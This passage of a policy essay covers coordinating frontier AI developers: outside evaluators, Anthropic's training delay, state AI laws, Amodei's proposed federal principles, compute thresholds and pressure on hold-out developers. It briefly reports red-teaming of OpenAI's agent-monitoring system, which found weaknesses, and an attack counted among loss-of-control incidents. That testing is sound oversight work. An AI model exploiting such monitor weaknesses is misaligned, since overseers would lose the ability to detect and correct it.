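Every evaluator has limited time and staff. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers got six days on site at OpenAI in total and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. In October, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, had three weeks to attack OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. Evaluators can also create security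 risks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though the key only gave access to public models.

### Anthropic's delay and the limits of acting alone

Anthropic moved the start of its next model's main training run from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Smaller research runs continued. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says no security incident caused the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, and Anthropic will extend the delay if the improvements are not good enough by January.

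A six-week delay uses up nearly half of a three-month lead, so Anthropic made a real sacrifice if it chose the delay. Sceptics quoted by Freedom Bunker think the company missed its schedule and called that restraint. The same account says Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus in late October, giving protection against theft as the reason. A company can face lawsuits over false statements in a prospectus, so this is better evidence than a blog post, but it doesn't show whether the training run would have been ready in November. An embedded evaluator could check that by comparing the original schedule with the state of the data, code and computers on the planned date.

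A single developer can therefore slow part of its work without a pact. But Anthropic released two new models in November, ten days before its shares began trading, and Google had released four since mid-October, so customers had little reason to notice Anthropic's delay. Rivals had finished their models before Anthropic announced the delay, so their releases don't prove that anyone took advantage of it.

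A negotiator would learn more from the delay if another company matched it. Anthropic could make matching it easier by publishing what it would count as a matching delay, for example no training run above a stated size between two dates, confirmed by an evaluator. A competition lawyer should review the wording first.

### Laws that apply to companies that sign nothing

A law is the most direct way to reach a hold-out, because it applies without the developer's consent. In the United States, states have acted first. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Meta and SpaceX have to obey both laws, whether or not they support coordination.

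The penalties are small. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Lawsuits may be a stronger threat. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

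Neither state law sends evaluators into a company. Of two California bills on outside checks introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state, and SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers, giving certified developers some protection in lawsuits. The final wording, status and starting date of both bills, and of Illinois's SB 315, need checking before anyone relies on them. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act is an even weaker backstop because it isn't law and will lapse in January 2027 if the present Congress doesn't pass it.

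In November Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law that would go much further than the state laws.

1. Developers assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency or licensed third party tests and audits the models, and the authorities can block one that poses an unacceptable risk.
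3. Independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's.
4. A much more capable model may not help to improve its successors for 60 to 90 days, and an agency can extend the wait.
5. The authorities can stop the training or use of a model whose safeguards do not match its abilities.

The waiting period is the most precise of the five. If a developer finishes a new frontier model every 120 days, Anthropic's present 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of that research 12% of the time, and a 90-day wait would keep it out 75% of the time. The developer could still use older models, so its research would slow by less than these percentages. Outsiders could not see a breach, but embedded evaluators could look for one in the records of which teams used which model.

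Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants developers to remain liable for careless harm even if they comply with the law, whereas SB 813 offered protection from such liability. thezvi agrees on both points but doubts that the risk assessments and audits would have "teeth". He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its own separate policy. A regulator should ask which of the two documents engineers must follow when a release is late.

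Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that the plan depends on a regulator whom nobody checks. A right of appeal to a court and published reasons for every blocked release would partly answer this objection. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which improves a bill's prospects, but the president can still veto it.

### Which developers a threshold catches

Any law for frontier developers has to define which companies it covers. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, says that Anthropic's lobbyists want Congress to set the threshold at 10²⁵ training operations. According to OhmyNews' *AI 속도조절론의 속내는 '인류 보호'가 아닌 경쟁자 제거?*, a Korean opinion piece, he argues that this would cover small companies, and that a start-up adapting an open model of that size would inherit all the duties. He wrote that "the regulatory capture could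 not be more obvious".

The figure comes from Sacks's account of private lobbying, and Congress or a journalist could settle the matter by asking Anthropic for the text. Amodei's public principles address companies at or near the frontier, which is hard to reconcile with such a low threshold. He had answered the general charge before Sacks made it. Lawfare quotes him as saying that Anthropic tries to exempt smaller companies, and he cites SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whose main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Start-ups dispute that these exemptions spare them the burden.

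A rough calculation helps to judge the charge. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. Active parameters are the adjustable numbers a model uses at a given moment, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training text. The table applies this rule to three models whose developers published both figures. For Grok 4, it uses an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing.

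| Model | Training operations | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁷ | Developer's revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | About 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, as part of SpaceX |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No | No | Not published |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, 2025) | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | No | No | No | Not published |

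Based on these models, a threshold of 10²⁵ covers two of the four developers, 10²⁶ covers one and 10²⁷ covers none. The revenue test covers Meta and SpaceX. All four companies have since trained newer models, so the table is useful for testing the rules but doesn't show which developers they would cover today.

Sacks is right that the 10²⁵ threshold is no longer close to the frontier. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it by June 2025, and OhmyNews puts today's Claude and Gemini models at around 10²⁷, a hundred times higher. But the table shows that this threshold would have missed two of the Chinese models that competed hardest with American ones, which weakens his claim that a low threshold mainly serves to catch rivals.

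Europe has a solution to the problem of adapted models. A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A start-up that adapts that model with 10²² operations uses 0.1% of the original computing, so it generally takes on none of those duties.

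A fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A legislature could apply the expensive duties, such as embedded evaluators, to developers above both 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. It could ask all developers above 10²⁵ operations for a short set of test results, and let an agency add any model that does well on a test for dangerous abilities. Raising the threshold to 10²⁷ would satisfy Sacks, but it might exempt a developer that trains more efficiently than Anthropic does.

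### Other pressure on a hold-out

Where no law applies, a government or coalition has to work through things the hold-out needs. The ratings are judgements.

| Means | Meta or SpaceX | A Chinese developer of open models | Someone running a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions in public purchasing | Moderate, if they want the contracts | Weak | None |
| Cloud companies | Weak, because both own data centres | Moderate, where foreign clouds offer its models | Moderate, if the person rents servers |
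| Chip suppliers | Strong in principle | Strong, through export controls | Weak |
| Insurance terms | Weak, unless a law requires cover | Weak | None |
| Access to shared information | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |

Public purchasing is the quickest of these for a government to use, because it needs no new regulator. It works best if the condition also covers government contractors. Suppose a developer sells $400 million of services a year to government agencies and $3 billion to their contractors, at a profit of 30%. A rule for agencies alone puts $120 million of profit at risk, and including contractors raises that to about $1 billion. The developer will meet a standard that costs less than the profit at risk. But a later administration could use the same power to demand fewer safeguards, so the condition should name a published test.

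Cloud companies and chip makers profit from a hold-out's growth, so they are unlikely to stop supplying it unless ordered to. A government could require each supplier to ask large customers for evidence of testing and to report those that have none.

Insurance terms work only if the law requires developers to have insurance, as Trout proposes. Developers can offer shared information immediately, and this could keep members from leaving in the earlier five-developer example. A group should still send urgent warnings to everyone, since criminals can use an outsider's unrepaired model to harm the public. It can reserve more expensive resources, such as test sets, detailed incident studies and help from evaluators, for developers that accept the standard.

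### Open models and Chinese developers

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to run its own checks first. The tester should also try to remove the safeguards by training the model further, because some users will. One workable rule is a staged release, in which the developer first sells access through its own servers for, say, 60 days, watches for misuse, and publishes the weights only if evaluators find no severe danger. This delays publication by two months, but the developer can still cancel it if something goes wrong.

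Open weights help regulators in one way, because anybody can download the model and test it without the developer's permission. A European or American institute could run the same cyberattack tests on every new Chinese open model and publish the results within days. The institute could not see how the developer trained the model or what the developer keeps for internal use, but foreign customers and cloud companies would know how the released model performed on the tests.

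The rest depends on governments. Alberto reports that Xi Jinping called Amodei's September plan a "Cold War playbook". Chinese developers are unlikely to admit an American evaluator such as METR. They might accept a Chinese one that uses a common test, especially if a US developer ran the test at the same time and both governments received the results. The White House and China have also agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Whether China uses it after the next serious incident will be better evidence of its cooperation than another signed agreement.

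AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a slower US frontier would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and less advanced methods to steal. Some Americans argue instead that any restraint at home helps China. The paper's argument is plausible for a developer that follows closely behind, but much less so for one that makes its own advances. Amodei combines pacing with tighter export controls on chips, but the controls make Chinese participation in a shared standard less likely. A coalition may have to choose whether to prioritize tighter controls or Chinese participation in a given year.

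### Indicators for an outsider

Without entering a company, outsiders can still collect evidence that a standard works. They need only public records, or answers that the company could give without revealing secrets.

| Indicator | Good sign | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who found an incident first | Usually the developer | Usually the victim or the press |
| Time from an incident to its discovery | It shortens from year to year | Nobody publishes it |
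| Version tested | The evaluator names it, and it matches the one released | Important changes follow the last test |
| Requests for access | The evaluator publishes how many the company refused | The contract forbids saying so |
| Redactions | A regulator has read the full text | Only the company has |
| After a critical report | The same evaluator returns | A new evaluator gets a narrower task |
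| Cost of compliance | A model waits, or loses a feature | No plan ever changes |
| Best model outside the agreement | Well behind the members' models on dangerous tasks | Level with them |

No single row is enough to judge compliance. A developer that looks harder for incidents will find more of them, so a rising count may be good news if the developer itself reported most of the cases. A perfect record is also suspicious. If a test is strict enough to fail one new model in five, the chance that ten consecutive models pass it is about 11%, so after ten passes an outsider should ask to see the test.
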